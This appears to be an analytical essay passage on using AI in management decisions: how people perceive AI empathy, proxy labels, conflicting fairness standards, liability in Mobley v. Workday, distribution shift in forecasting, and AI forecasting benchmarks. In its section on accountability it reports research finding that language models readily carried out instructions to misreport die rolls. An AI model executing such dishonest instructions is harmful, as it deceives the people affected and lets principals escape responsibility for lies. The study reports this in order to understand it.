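The closest experiments concern emotional support. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants received replies to emotional situations they had described. AI wrote the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. Ratings of supposedly human replies fell if participants suspected that AI had helped.

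*Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025) reports a class project that repeated one of these studies with a newer model and 272 people. Replies labelled as human averaged 9.15 out of 10 for empathy, and those labelled as AI averaged 8.46. The difference was somewhat larger than in the original (d = 0.47 compared with 0.34). It was clear for sharing the person's feelings and for caring, but the difference for understanding them could have been due to chance.

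Both experiments put different labels on the same kind of text, but a firm has to choose between a message written by software and one written by a manager, and the software may write better. In the first of two experiments by Festor and colleagues, 641 people rated the overall quality of relationship advice from 1 to 5. Correctly labelled AI advice averaged 3.91, and correctly labelled human advice averaged 3.64. Labelling the AI advice as human raised its average to 4.13, but the overall effect of labels did not pass the researchers' strict test. The researchers had chosen texts that seemed especially human, and participants were judging advice meant for somebody else. Outsiders also preferred AI's replies in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, where some of the human replies came from trained crisis responders.

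People who want support for themselves often prefer to get it from a human. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose between a human reply and an AI reply, both truthfully labelled. Across four studies, participants chose the human more often, but rated the AI's replies higher when they chose those. Because participants rated only the replies they had chosen, people already comfortable with AI may have supplied more of its ratings.

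In these experiments the writer had no power over the reader. An employee who has lost a promotion may want sympathy, but she also wants to know why she lost it and what she can do about it. If the AI label mainly makes readers feel less cared for, it may weaken an explanation less than it weakens an apology, though none of these experiments tested that at work. The explanation would also have to be true. A chatbot that sees only a deputy's score could give him a kind and plausible reason that had nothing to do with the score, and he might spend a year improving the wrong thing.

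Managers could also use AI to help them write. *Human 2.0?*, a review of AI and well-being, describes a randomised trial in which AI suggestions led people to express more empathy towards those seeking support. The effect was stronger for people who had found expressing empathy difficult at first. A blunt manager might benefit, although her staff may think less of a kind message if they suspect AI helped write it.

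## Which ethical judgements can a trained model miss?

The deputy who lost marks because he cannot work late shifts is objecting to the criterion itself. An objection like his can rest on four problems. The model may predict something other than what the firm ought to value. It may meet one standard of fairness between groups and fail another. It may score him on what other people did. Or the firm may have given the model a decision for which nobody is then accountable.

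### Predicting the wrong thing

A model's label is the outcome it learns to predict. Firms seldom have a record of what they really want, so they use a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for it. The retailer uses first-year sales growth. If it used past appraisal scores instead, the model would learn to predict which deputies tend to get high ratings from managers, including any who got them through friendship.

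*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes algorithms that predict something other than what their designers want to know. A recommender system predicts clicks, but its designers want to know what people prefer, and people can click mindlessly. An algorithm that automates a radiologist's work predicts the diagnosis she would make in the moment, but its designers want the one she would make on reflection. An appraisal that a manager fills in on a busy afternoon also records a judgement made in the moment rather than on reflection.

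A label can also leave out consequences that the decision maker cares about, which are called omitted payoffs. Suppose the retailer's model predicts that sales will grow by 6 percent under one deputy and 5 percent under another. The regional manager expects five people to resign under the first and one under the second. If each resignation is as bad as losing half a percentage point of growth, the first deputy is worth 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 and the second 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. The manager is right to override the ranking and promote the second. But if head office reviews her choices by sales growth alone, it will count this one as a mistake.

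*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared an algorithm with judges who decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail. The algorithm predicted a single outcome, while judges might also care about racial inequities or about violent crime in particular. In a simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.8 percent without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by 42 percent without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the gains were possible with a smaller percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail.

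So these omitted payoffs don't explain why the judges did worse. However, the check works only for payoffs that somebody has measured. Courts have records of violent crimes, but they may have no record of how a month in jail affected a defendant's children.

A label can mislead even when the facts behind it are right. Suppose the retailer wants software to flag breaches of its dress code. It could pay people to label facts in photographs, such as whether a skirt is short, and then apply the rule automatically. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this approach with invented rules on clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. They collected 2,000 images or comments for each rule. For each item, 20 people reported only whether certain facts were present, and the researchers worked out from their answers whether the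 rule had been broken. Another 20 read the rule and judged for themselves whether the item broke it.

People were more lenient when they judged whether a rule had been broken than when they labelled the facts. The share who found a violation differed by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments, and by about 20 points for meals and dogs. Telling the people who labelled facts what the setting was did not remove the difference. Models trained on the factual labels found more violations than human judges did under all four rules.

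The participants were online workers with no stake in the rules, so a shop manager might be more or less lenient. But the fault lies in how the researchers collected the labels, and a firm can correct it by asking people for the judgement it wants the model to reproduce. This helps even if nobody reviews each case afterwards.

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that whether a model copies the prejudices in past hiring decisions depends on how inconsistently people made those decisions. Suppose the retailer's interviewers looked down on applicants without a degree but let a few through on some days. The records show how those few did, and a model can learn from them that the interviewers underrated applicants without degrees. If the interviewers rejected every such applicant, the records contain no evidence against the prejudice, and the model will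 repeat it or make it worse. A firm can create the missing evidence by interviewing some applicants whom its model is unsure about, if somebody accepts that a few of those interviews will be wasted.

### When fairness standards conflict

Suppose the retailer also scores its staff for the risk that they will leave within a year, and offers a management course only to those marked low risk. It has two groups of 100 employees, with these results:

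| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked high risk, and leave | 48 | 12 |
| Marked high risk, but stay | 32 | 8 |
| Marked low risk, but leave | 2 | 8 |
| Marked low risk, and stay | 18 | 72 |

In both groups, 60 percent of those marked high risk leave, as do 10 percent of those marked low risk. The score is therefore calibrated, meaning that a given mark implies the same risk in either group. But the model wrongly marked as high risk 32 of the 50 people in group A who stay, or 64 percent, compared with 8 of the 80 in group B, or 10 percent. An employee who stays is therefore more than six times as likely to lose a place on the course in group A as in group B.

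Nobody has to rig the model to produce this result. It follows from the fact that half of group A leaves, compared with a fifth of group B. Chouldechova set out the relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017):

share of stayers marked high = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × c.

The share of stayers wrongly marked high is p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c, where p is the share of the group who leave, v is the share of those marked high who leave, and c is the share of leavers whom the model marks high. This gives 1 × 0.67 × 0.96 = 0.64 for group A and 0.25 × 0.67 × 0.60 = 0.10 for group B. If v is the same in both groups but p is not, the firm can equalise the share of stayers wrongly marked high only by marking high very different shares of the leavers in each group.

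In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a more general result about three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, people who stay have the same average score in both groups, and people who leave do too. If each mark in the example counts as a score of 0.6 or 0.1, stayers average 0.42 in group A and 0.15 in group B, and leavers average 0.58 and 0.40.

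The core of the proof is short. In a calibrated system, a group's average score must equal p, the share who leave. If stayers average x and leavers average y, then

(1 − p)x + py = p, so x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p).

If x and y are the same in both groups, p must be the same too, unless x is 0 and y is 1, which means the model predicts everyone's behaviour perfectly. No method can meet all three conditions unless p is the same in both groups or the predictions are perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a method can come close to meeting all three only when the situation is close to one of these two cases.

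Journalists showed that COMPAS, an American tool for estimating the risk that defendants will reoffend, wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher risk more often than white ones. Other analysts replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both findings can be true of the same tool.

The theorem applies to people as well as software, so a regional manager who estimated each employee's risk herself would face the same conflict. She could mark fewer of the stayers in group A as high risk, but her low-risk label would then be less reliable for that group. Suppose she wants only 10 percent of them marked high, as in group B. She can't tell which of the 80 people marked high will stay, so she has to choose about 67 of them at random and mark them low instead. Nearly half the people marked low risk in group A would then leave within a year, compared with 10 percent in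 group B.

Which standard matters more depends partly on how the firm uses the score. If the firm denies employees with high scores a place on a course, the stayers whom the model wrongly scored high have a grievance, and most of them are in group A. If it instead offers employees with high scores a bonus to stay, those who were thinking of leaving and got no offer have a grievance. The model missed 4 percent of the leavers in group A and 40 percent in group B, so group B would have the stronger complaint.

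Better data could reduce the conflict by making predictions more accurate, but a person at the retailer would still have to decide whose complaint should count for more. That decision should come before the firm scores anyone, because a manager who sees one employee at a time cannot see the totals. Someone should also ask why half of group A leaves. If the firm gives that group the worst shifts, sharing them out fairly might bring the two leaving rates closer together and so reduce the conflict.

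### Judging people by what others did

The model may mark an employee in group A as high risk because people with similar records left, even if she intends to stay for twenty years. In the model used by Kleinberg and colleagues, nothing distinguishes people whose recorded facts are the same. The 60 percent figure is correct for the 80 people marked high risk, but it doesn't show which 48 of them will leave.

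Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, discusses the ideal of individual justice, which requires a decision maker to assess each case on its own merits without generalising from other cases. This ideal is a reason to involve a person even if the software becomes more accurate. It differs from the worry that an algorithm overlooks what is unusual about someone, because an employee who is typical of people with her record can still object that their conduct is not evidence of hers.

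If individual justice ruled out all generalisation, no manager could practise it, because people generalise too. A regional manager who talks to an employee and decides that the employee is committed is relying on her experience of other people who sounded just as committed. She has met far fewer such people than the model has records of, and she may not realise that she is making the comparison. Collecting more facts about the employee only narrows the group of similar people used for comparison.

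A weaker version is easier to defend, namely that the firm should let people put forward facts about themselves and should not blame them for what others did. The argument is strongest when a decision implies guilt. Suppose the retailer knows that 19 of a shop's 20 staff have stolen stock, but not which 19. Each of them is 95 percent likely to be a thief, yet few people would think it right to dismiss any of them on that basis alone. A place on a training course is different because it depends on what someone will do next year, so the firm can hardly avoid some kind of prediction, whether a manager or a model makes it.

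Hearing people out also favours those who argue well. If the manager makes an exception for the employee but not for a shyer colleague with the same record, she may have learned something true about the first employee, or she may just have rewarded confidence.

### Who answers for the decision?

People may behave worse when they act through a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues ran experiments in which participants could earn more by having a machine misreport a die roll. Participants asked for more cheating when they could set the machine a broad goal or choose its training examples than when they had to write explicit rules. A vague instruction let them profit from a lie without spelling it out. Language models were also far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions.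 Added safeguards reduced this but usually did not eliminate it.

The same temptation could arise in a shop, although running one is very different from rolling a die. Head office can tell scheduling software to minimise labour costs without telling anyone to deny staff their breaks. A supervisor told outright to deny breaks might refuse, or at least ask for the order in writing.

The American case of Mobley v. Workday concerns who is legally responsible when software screens job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, claimed employers using Workday's software had rejected him between 80 and 100 times. In 2023 he sued Workday itself. According to ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination in 2024, but ruled that Workday could count as an employer for the purposes of the case.

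In June 2026 Judge Lin let most of the remaining claims against Workday go ahead. Lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explain that California's employment law may protect applicants who live elsewhere, because the applicants allege that Workday runs the screening from its California headquarters. Lin also kept a claim that the software filters people by proxies such as gaps in their employment history, which could count against someone who had been ill. That claim also raises the problem of individual justice, since an applicant may have a gap for reasons unrelated to how well he works.

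The parties are now arguing over whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined a collective claim of age discrimination, which Lin preliminarily certified in May 2025. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked for class status on claims of age, sex, disability and race discrimination. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports their argument that the expense and complexity of the case made individual lawsuits unrealistic. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that she will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. As of mid-November 2026, no court had decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

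Workday's defence relies largely on human involvement. It describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject. Each customer also chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and how to configure them. Workday adds that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled such a feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

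Workday has a point, because a score that a recruiter never looked at can't have lost anyone a job. But an applicant who hears nothing back can't tell whether a recruiter ignored the score, followed it or never saw his application. If the court accepts that responsibility lies with each recruiter, he may have to pursue hundreds of employers one by one, and some of them may understand little about how the software ranked him. A recruiter could also take the blame for a score she had no way to check. Requiring a person to make the final decision therefore settles who answers for it only if that person knows what the software did and can explain it to the applicant.

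### Biased people and testable models

Human judgement is not a neutral alternative to software. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) estimates that racial discrimination accounts for about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants before New York City judges. It finds evidence both of racial bias and of judges using race as a guide to risk.

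Showing this required new statistical methods and a court system that assigns cases to judges almost at random. A retailer has no such random assignment, because each regional manager chooses among her own deputies. If one manager promotes few women, the firm can't readily tell whether she is biased or had few strong female candidates, and she may not know either.

A model is easier to test than a person's judgement. The retailer can score the same employee twice, changing one fact, and see whether the result changes. Before anyone loses a place on a course, it can also calculate how many employees in each group the model would wrongly mark as likely to leave. In a theoretical model by Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, if firms must disclose their algorithms, using them strictly reduces discrimination compared with leaving every decision to people. They present this as a baseline, so anyone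 who expects the opposite should be able to say which of their assumptions fails in practice.

A firm or court may lack the data to test whether a model treats people fairly. Leaving age out of a model does not show that it treats older people fairly, and checking this requires the applicants' ages. Workday told ITPro that its technology uses only job qualifications, not traits such as race, age or disability. According to Workday, the data that the plaintiffs obtained did not include applicants' ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age.

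### Human and AI scores for the same interviews

Avery and colleagues made a direct comparison in their experiment with technology jobs. Four experienced recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool separately scored about 1,000 recorded interviews on the same criteria. These came only from people willing to complete a recorded interview, after more than half of those invited had dropped out. The table shows who would have made each shortlist:

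| | Everyone scored | Recruiters' top quarter | AI's top quarter | AI's top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 58.8% | 62.9% | 48.1% | 42.2% |
| Underrepresented minorities | 32.4% | 30.3% | 37.4% | 42.0% |

The minorities here are mainly Black and Hispanic applicants. Relative to other applicants, the AI scored them and women higher than the recruiters did. It differed from the recruiters even though it had learned from more than 125,000 interviews rated by human experts, which could have taught it the same preferences. This may be because the AI read only transcripts, whereas the recruiters saw or heard the applicants. The experiment therefore compares two sets of information as well as two kinds of judge.

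The recruiters' shortlist was closer to the make-up of the whole group than the AI's was, but that doesn't make it fairer, because the women who applied may have been better candidates on average. To compare the two sets of scores, the researchers looked up applicants' LinkedIn profiles about a year later. An applicant whose AI score was one standard deviation higher was 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' score. When the researchers used both scores together, the AI's score kept almost all its predictive value and the recruiters' score lost most of its value, although the gap between the two narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI had a clearer advantage in predicting who held a senior job title, an outcome the researchers had not planned to test.

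The recruiters had recognisable weaknesses. Their scores for an applicant's first answer correlated above .80 with their scores for each later answer, compared with about .49 to .56 for the AI. This suggests that the recruiters formed an impression early and kept it. Their scores became less predictive as the day went on, and they gave so many applicants the same score that the cut-off for their top quarter was also the cut-off for their top tenth.

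This is good evidence against treating a recruiter's opinion as the standard of fairness, but weaker evidence that the AI picks better employees. Its score explained only about 2 percent of the variation in who found a new job or role. Finding a job is also a proxy label, since other employers may be prejudiced too. Many large firms use the same interview platform, so some applicants may have found work partly because the same software scored them well elsewhere. A firm would learn more from records of how its hires performed, but those records would leave out everyone it turned away.

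## Why do models trained on past data fail on new events?

Even perfect records of how a firm's hires performed cover only the jobs of the past. Kuncel and colleagues reply that jobs change slowly, which is a fair answer in hiring. But demand for groceries can triple in a week, and a model will still produce a forecast even if its training data include no such week.

### What training does

A training procedure looks for the rule that would have made the smallest errors on past cases. Write x for what the firm knew in one case, y for what then happened and f(x) for the model's prediction. A common procedure chooses the f that minimises

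(1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

across the n cases on record. Squaring the errors makes one large miss count for more than several small ones.

A model's low error on old cases carries over to new ones if both come from the same distribution, meaning each combination of facts and outcome is as likely as before. Researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the training data and the cases the model is now used on. The retailer's analysts can't rule out such a shift by testing their model on records they set aside, because those records come from the same years as the training data, so the test only measures how well the model handles similar cases.

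Training also gives little weight to rare events. The average error depends mostly on common cases, so minimising it allows bad predictions in a few unusual weeks if that improves predictions in ordinary ones. A kind of event that never occurred in the training data has no effect on that average.

### A run on the shelves

Suppose the retailer has found that a shop's sales of toilet paper next week are usually 0.9 times this week's sales plus 10 packs. After a week of 100 packs the model predicts 100, and after a busy week of 120 it predicts 118. Then a rumour of shortages sets off panic buying, and the shop sells 300. The model predicts 280 for the following week, but shoppers have stocked up and buy only 40. A shop that ordered 280 packs has 240 left over.

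The figure of 300 is far outside the recorded range, so there is no data on whether the line stays straight that far out. The relation between one week's sales and the next has also changed. High sales used to be a sign of strong demand, but this time they meant that cupboards were full.

The relation between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts can change even when the inputs look normal. If a discount chain opens next door to a shop, a normal week with sales of 100 packs may be followed by a week with sales of 70, and someone checking the first week's figure would see nothing odd.

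The damage to the average depends on how often such weeks occur. Say the model is 5 packs out in an ordinary week and 240 out in a panic week. If one week in 200 is a panic week, the average error is

0.995 × 5 + 0.005 × 240 ≈ 6.2 packs.

If one week in five is a panic week, the model's average error is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 240 = 52 packs. This average changes with the share of panic weeks, even though the model makes the same errors in each kind of week.

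### When using the model changes behaviour

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that governments could not safely use relationships found in past data to predict the effects of a new policy, because people would change their behaviour once they expected the policy. His argument, known as the Lucas critique, also applies to firms.

Suppose a bakery counter sells 100 rolls on Thursday and 100 on Friday at £1 each, taking £200. On a few past Fridays the manager cut the price to 70p without warning and sold 150, which raised the two days' takings to £205. A pricing model trained on those records recommends the cut every Friday. Once customers notice the pattern, 40 of Thursday's regulars wait a day, so the counter sells 60 rolls at full price and 190 at 70p, taking £193. The model had correctly learned how customers respond to a surprise cut, but they now expect one every Friday.

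The firm would have needed evidence on what customers do when they expect the cut, since more records of surprise cuts would not have helped. It could perhaps have gathered this evidence by trying the policy in a few shops for several months.

### How rare is an event that has never happened?

The retailer has ten years of monthly records, and none of the 120 months contains a run on the shelves. It would be wrong to conclude that the risk is close to zero. If the chance is p in each month and the months are independent, the chance of seeing no such event in n months is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this at 5 percent gives

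p ≈ 3 / n,

a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. For 120 months it gives 2.5 percent. An event with that monthly probability has about a 26 percent chance of happening within a year (1 − 0.975¹²), so ten quiet years are just about compatible with an event that comes once every three or four years. They are equally compatible with one that comes once in a thousand. The records cannot tell the retailer which it faces.

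Firms are also exposed to many different rare events. If ten independent events each have a 0.5 percent chance of happening in any month, there is a 45 percent chance that at least one will happen within a year. A firm can therefore expect something unprecedented fairly often without knowing what it will be.

### Storms left out of the training data

Weather forecasting provides a clearer test than business of how models trained on past data handle new events, because weather outcomes are recorded worldwide and there is a good alternative to compare these models with. The newer AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, while physics-based models calculate the weather from equations for how air, heat and moisture behave.

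In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained an AI model called FourCastNet without the strongest storms and then tested it on some. They removed every sample from 1979 to 2015 in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed roughly every cyclone of Category 3 to 5. It also removed a quarter of the data, so they trained a comparison version on a set of the same size that kept all the strong storms. They then tested the versions on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

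The versions trained on strong storms forecast these cyclones fairly well, though they made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms predicted that the cyclones would strengthen until they neared 988 hectopascals and then almost stop strengthening. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles an hour in a day in 2023, but all of this version's forecasts for it began with the storm weakening. The predicted pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals for five days, whereas a Category 5 storm in these data falls below 970.

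The usual quality checks would not have caught this. The version trained without strong storms was about as accurate as the others on ordinary weather around the world and on weak cyclones. It also predicted the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well. A forecaster who relied on its overall record would have expected a moderate storm.

Sun and colleagues then removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean basin at a time. Versions trained without strong western Pacific cyclones could still forecast some of them, evidently because they had learned from those in other oceans. Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressure was just as low, because different physical processes drive them.

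In April 2024, about 60 millimetres of rain fell in twelve hours over the area around Dubai, where the most in the training data was 33. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* that two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less than 33. The researchers found many similar storms with as much rain elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, and they think the models transferred what they had learned from those. They found no evidence that the models could predict extreme rain by extrapolating from weaker storms. They did not retrain these models from scratch without the distant storms, as they had with FourCastNet, so their explanation is less certain here than in the cyclone experiment.

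This suggests that a month of sales data from a country where panic buying has already happened could be more useful to the retailer than another ten ordinary years of data from its own shops, if shoppers there behave much like its own.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues made a broader comparison in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). They divided the world into a grid and defined a record as a temperature or wind speed more extreme than any in the same cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Records are rare in any one cell, but the whole grid had 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, often because the same heatwave set records in neighbouring cells.

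Most of the AI models forecast temperature more accurately overall than the leading European physics-based model, and all of them forecast wind more accurately. But for record-breaking weather, the physics-based model was more accurate at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the models' predictions.

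Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that the comparison was unfair. The AI models in it had learned to minimise squared error, which favours forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that tomorrow will reach 30 degrees and a 10 percent chance that it will reach a record 40. The best forecast by this measure is 31, which would not be a record. A single run of a physics-based model gives one possible future, so it will sometimes show 40, which may be a correct forecast of the record or a false alarm.

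Wessel and colleagues therefore compared how well systems that produce a set of forecasts predicted heat over land in 2022. They counted how often a record was hotter than every forecast in the set. They also used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). A lower score is better.

| | Records hotter than every forecast | Reduction in Brier score for records, three days ahead |
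|---|---|---|
| Physics-based model | 39–45% | (baseline) |
| Physics-based model with statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 24% |

Zhang later co-wrote a study of such comparisons, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It found that the physics-based model tends to do better when researchers look only at records that occurred, while AI models generally do better on measures that also penalise false alarms. In the study's test, the AI models mostly erred by missing extremes and the physics-based model by predicting too many. Looking only at records that occurred favours a model that predicts too many extremes, because its false alarms aren't counted. In the earlier paper, Zhang and colleagues had tried to allow for this by also examining cases where the forecast,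 rather than the weather, broke the record, and the physics-based model still did better.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) also found AI forecasts of extremes more informative in most settings once a statistical correction removed their systematic errors. So the claim that AI models can't forecast record weather is too strong. But this doesn't mean they can forecast anything, because Wessel and colleagues' records were new to one place and month, and a model may have seen equally hot weather elsewhere. FourCastNet failed when no comparable storm was left anywhere in its data.

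A model can forecast one part of a rare event, such as a cyclone, well and another part badly. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that WeatherNext 2 forecast a storm's location better than the physics-based system for about 90 percent of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, but it tended to underestimate the strongest winds. An older AI model, Pangu-Weather, predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall but worse for storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023, according to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025).

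### Shops and hospitals in 2020

When COVID-19 reached the United States, the grocery delivery company Instacart was using a model to predict whether a store would have an item on the shelf. From the middle of March 2020, the predictions became increasingly inaccurate. Fortune (2020) reports that a measure of how many items shoppers found in a store fell from 93 to 61 percent, which alerted engineers that they needed to retrain the model. Instacart later said that supply problems and labour shortages changed stock levels so fast that the model had difficulty keeping up. This is a fairly clear failure caused by distribution shift, because the company could compare each prediction with what was on the shelf.

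The Epic Sepsis Model is a less clear case. It warns hospital staff about patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan switched off the model's alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 percent.

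Part of that rise came from a change in who was in hospital. The number of patients fell by 35 percent as hospitals cancelled planned operations. If only patients without alerts had stayed away, the same 953 daily alerts would have covered 14 percent of the remaining patients. But alerts also rose to 1,363 a day, and many of the extra ones may have been right, since the remaining patients were sicker on average. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their figures show that staff had far more alerts to deal with, but not that the model's predictions had become worse.

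They add that even correct alerts might have misled staff, because hospitals had designed many of their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections, and COVID-19 is caused by a virus. A new event can therefore make the usual response to a prediction inappropriate even when the prediction is accurate.

### How far was the model to blame at Zillow?

The American property website Zillow is the usual example of an algorithm that ruined a business. In 2018 it began buying homes at prices guided by software, making light repairs and reselling them. It aimed to buy 5,000 homes a month by 2024, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). In November 2021 it closed the business and announced that it would lay off a quarter of its staff.

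Zillow had long published estimates of home values. *Zillow’s home-buying debacle shows how hard it is to use AI* reports that half of the estimates for homes already on the market came within 1.9 percent of the sale price, and half of those for other homes came within 6.9 percent. But to profit from buying a home, Zillow had to predict what it would sell for three to six months later. The Real Deal (2021) quotes chief executive Rich Barton as saying that the error rate had been "far more volatile than we ever expected possible".

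A good record on individual homes did not protect the firm, because errors that all the homes share do not cancel out. Suppose each forecast has an independent error of about 7 percent. Over 10,000 similar homes, the average error shrinks to about

7 / √10,000 = 0.07 percent.

If the model's forecast for the whole market is 5 percent too high, Zillow overpays by about 5 percent on average, however many homes it buys. Sellers could increase the overpayment, since an owner who knows about a damp basement will accept an offer that doesn't account for it, and an owner whose home Zillow has undervalued will refuse.

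House prices boomed from the summer of 2020, and by the spring of 2021 Zillow's software was predicting them poorly, according to Fortune (2022). But Fortune also reports that Zillow responded to a profitable first quarter by buying homes much faster. It acquired almost 10,000 in the third quarter of 2021. The analyst Mike DelPrete told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Zillow had "missed the off-ramp", and The Real Deal notes that many people had warned for months that the company did not have a grip on pricing.

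Homes also took longer to sell. Bloomberg found that the median time between purchase and sale rose from about 50 days for homes sold in March to 84 in October, so the software had to forecast further ahead. Zillow had earlier blamed labour shortages for slowing its repairs. Its loans limited the number of homes it could hold for more than six months.

When Zillow closed its home-buying business, it owned 9,800 homes and had agreed to buy another 8,200, Fortune (2021) reports. According to Bloomberg, it reduced their value in its accounts by up to $569 million, or about $30,000 each. The same mistake on a quarter as many homes would have lost about $140 million. The forecasting error explains why Zillow lost money on each home, but much of the total loss came from its managers' decision to buy so many homes based on those forecasts.

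### Can current AI systems deal with something new?

The models at Instacart and Zillow each predicted one kind of quantity from past records of it. Current general-purpose systems, such as those behind chatbots, can also reason about problems described in words or pictures, so they may fail differently on new events.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, identify the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached about 30 percent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September.

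ARC Prize's standard software carries forward only the notes a model saves. Astra also scored 99.9 percent with different software that preserves its reasoning from one step to the next. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with that software even with its reasoning effort turned off. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect with an earlier model. Some of the low scores were therefore due to models losing their earlier reasoning. The 62.7 percent score is the fair one to compare with the earlier scores, and even that is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI can only repeat what it has seen.

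But a player of these games can learn everything that matters by trial and error. The retailer has to place its order for the week after a panic before it knows what shoppers will do, and it can't repeat the week if it gets the order wrong.

Forecasting tournaments are closer to that situation, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have an exceptional record of predicting events. It did not find a statistically significant difference in accuracy between them and several leading systems. The p-value for a system from Cassi AI was 0.41, so a gap like the one observed would not be unusual if the two were equally good. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results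 are compatible with equal skill but don't prove it.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the idea that AI has caught up. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gives Brier scores of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI on questions taken from prediction markets. That is roughly the difference between always giving the actual outcome a probability of 80 percent and always giving it 76 percent. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but people were also slightly ahead in other contests. In a Metaculus tournament in the first months of 2026, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions, professional forecasters narrowly beat the bots. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the top two places in another Metaculus contest and an AI system came third. That contest had only about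 fifty questions, so luck mattered a great deal.

On this evidence, the best AI systems forecast about as well as very good human forecasters, or slightly worse, and they answer a question about an election far better than a rule fitted to past sales could. Some of the systems search the news, as a human forecaster would. Tournament questions cover things that people have thought to ask about, and usually have written plenty about, so they do not show how a system copes with an event that nobody has mentioned to it.

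### Reasoning without the facts

If the retailer gave a current language model the week's sales of 300 packs and a news story about panic buying, the model could probably infer that shoppers now have full cupboards and will buy less. It could do this even if the retailer's own records included no past panic.

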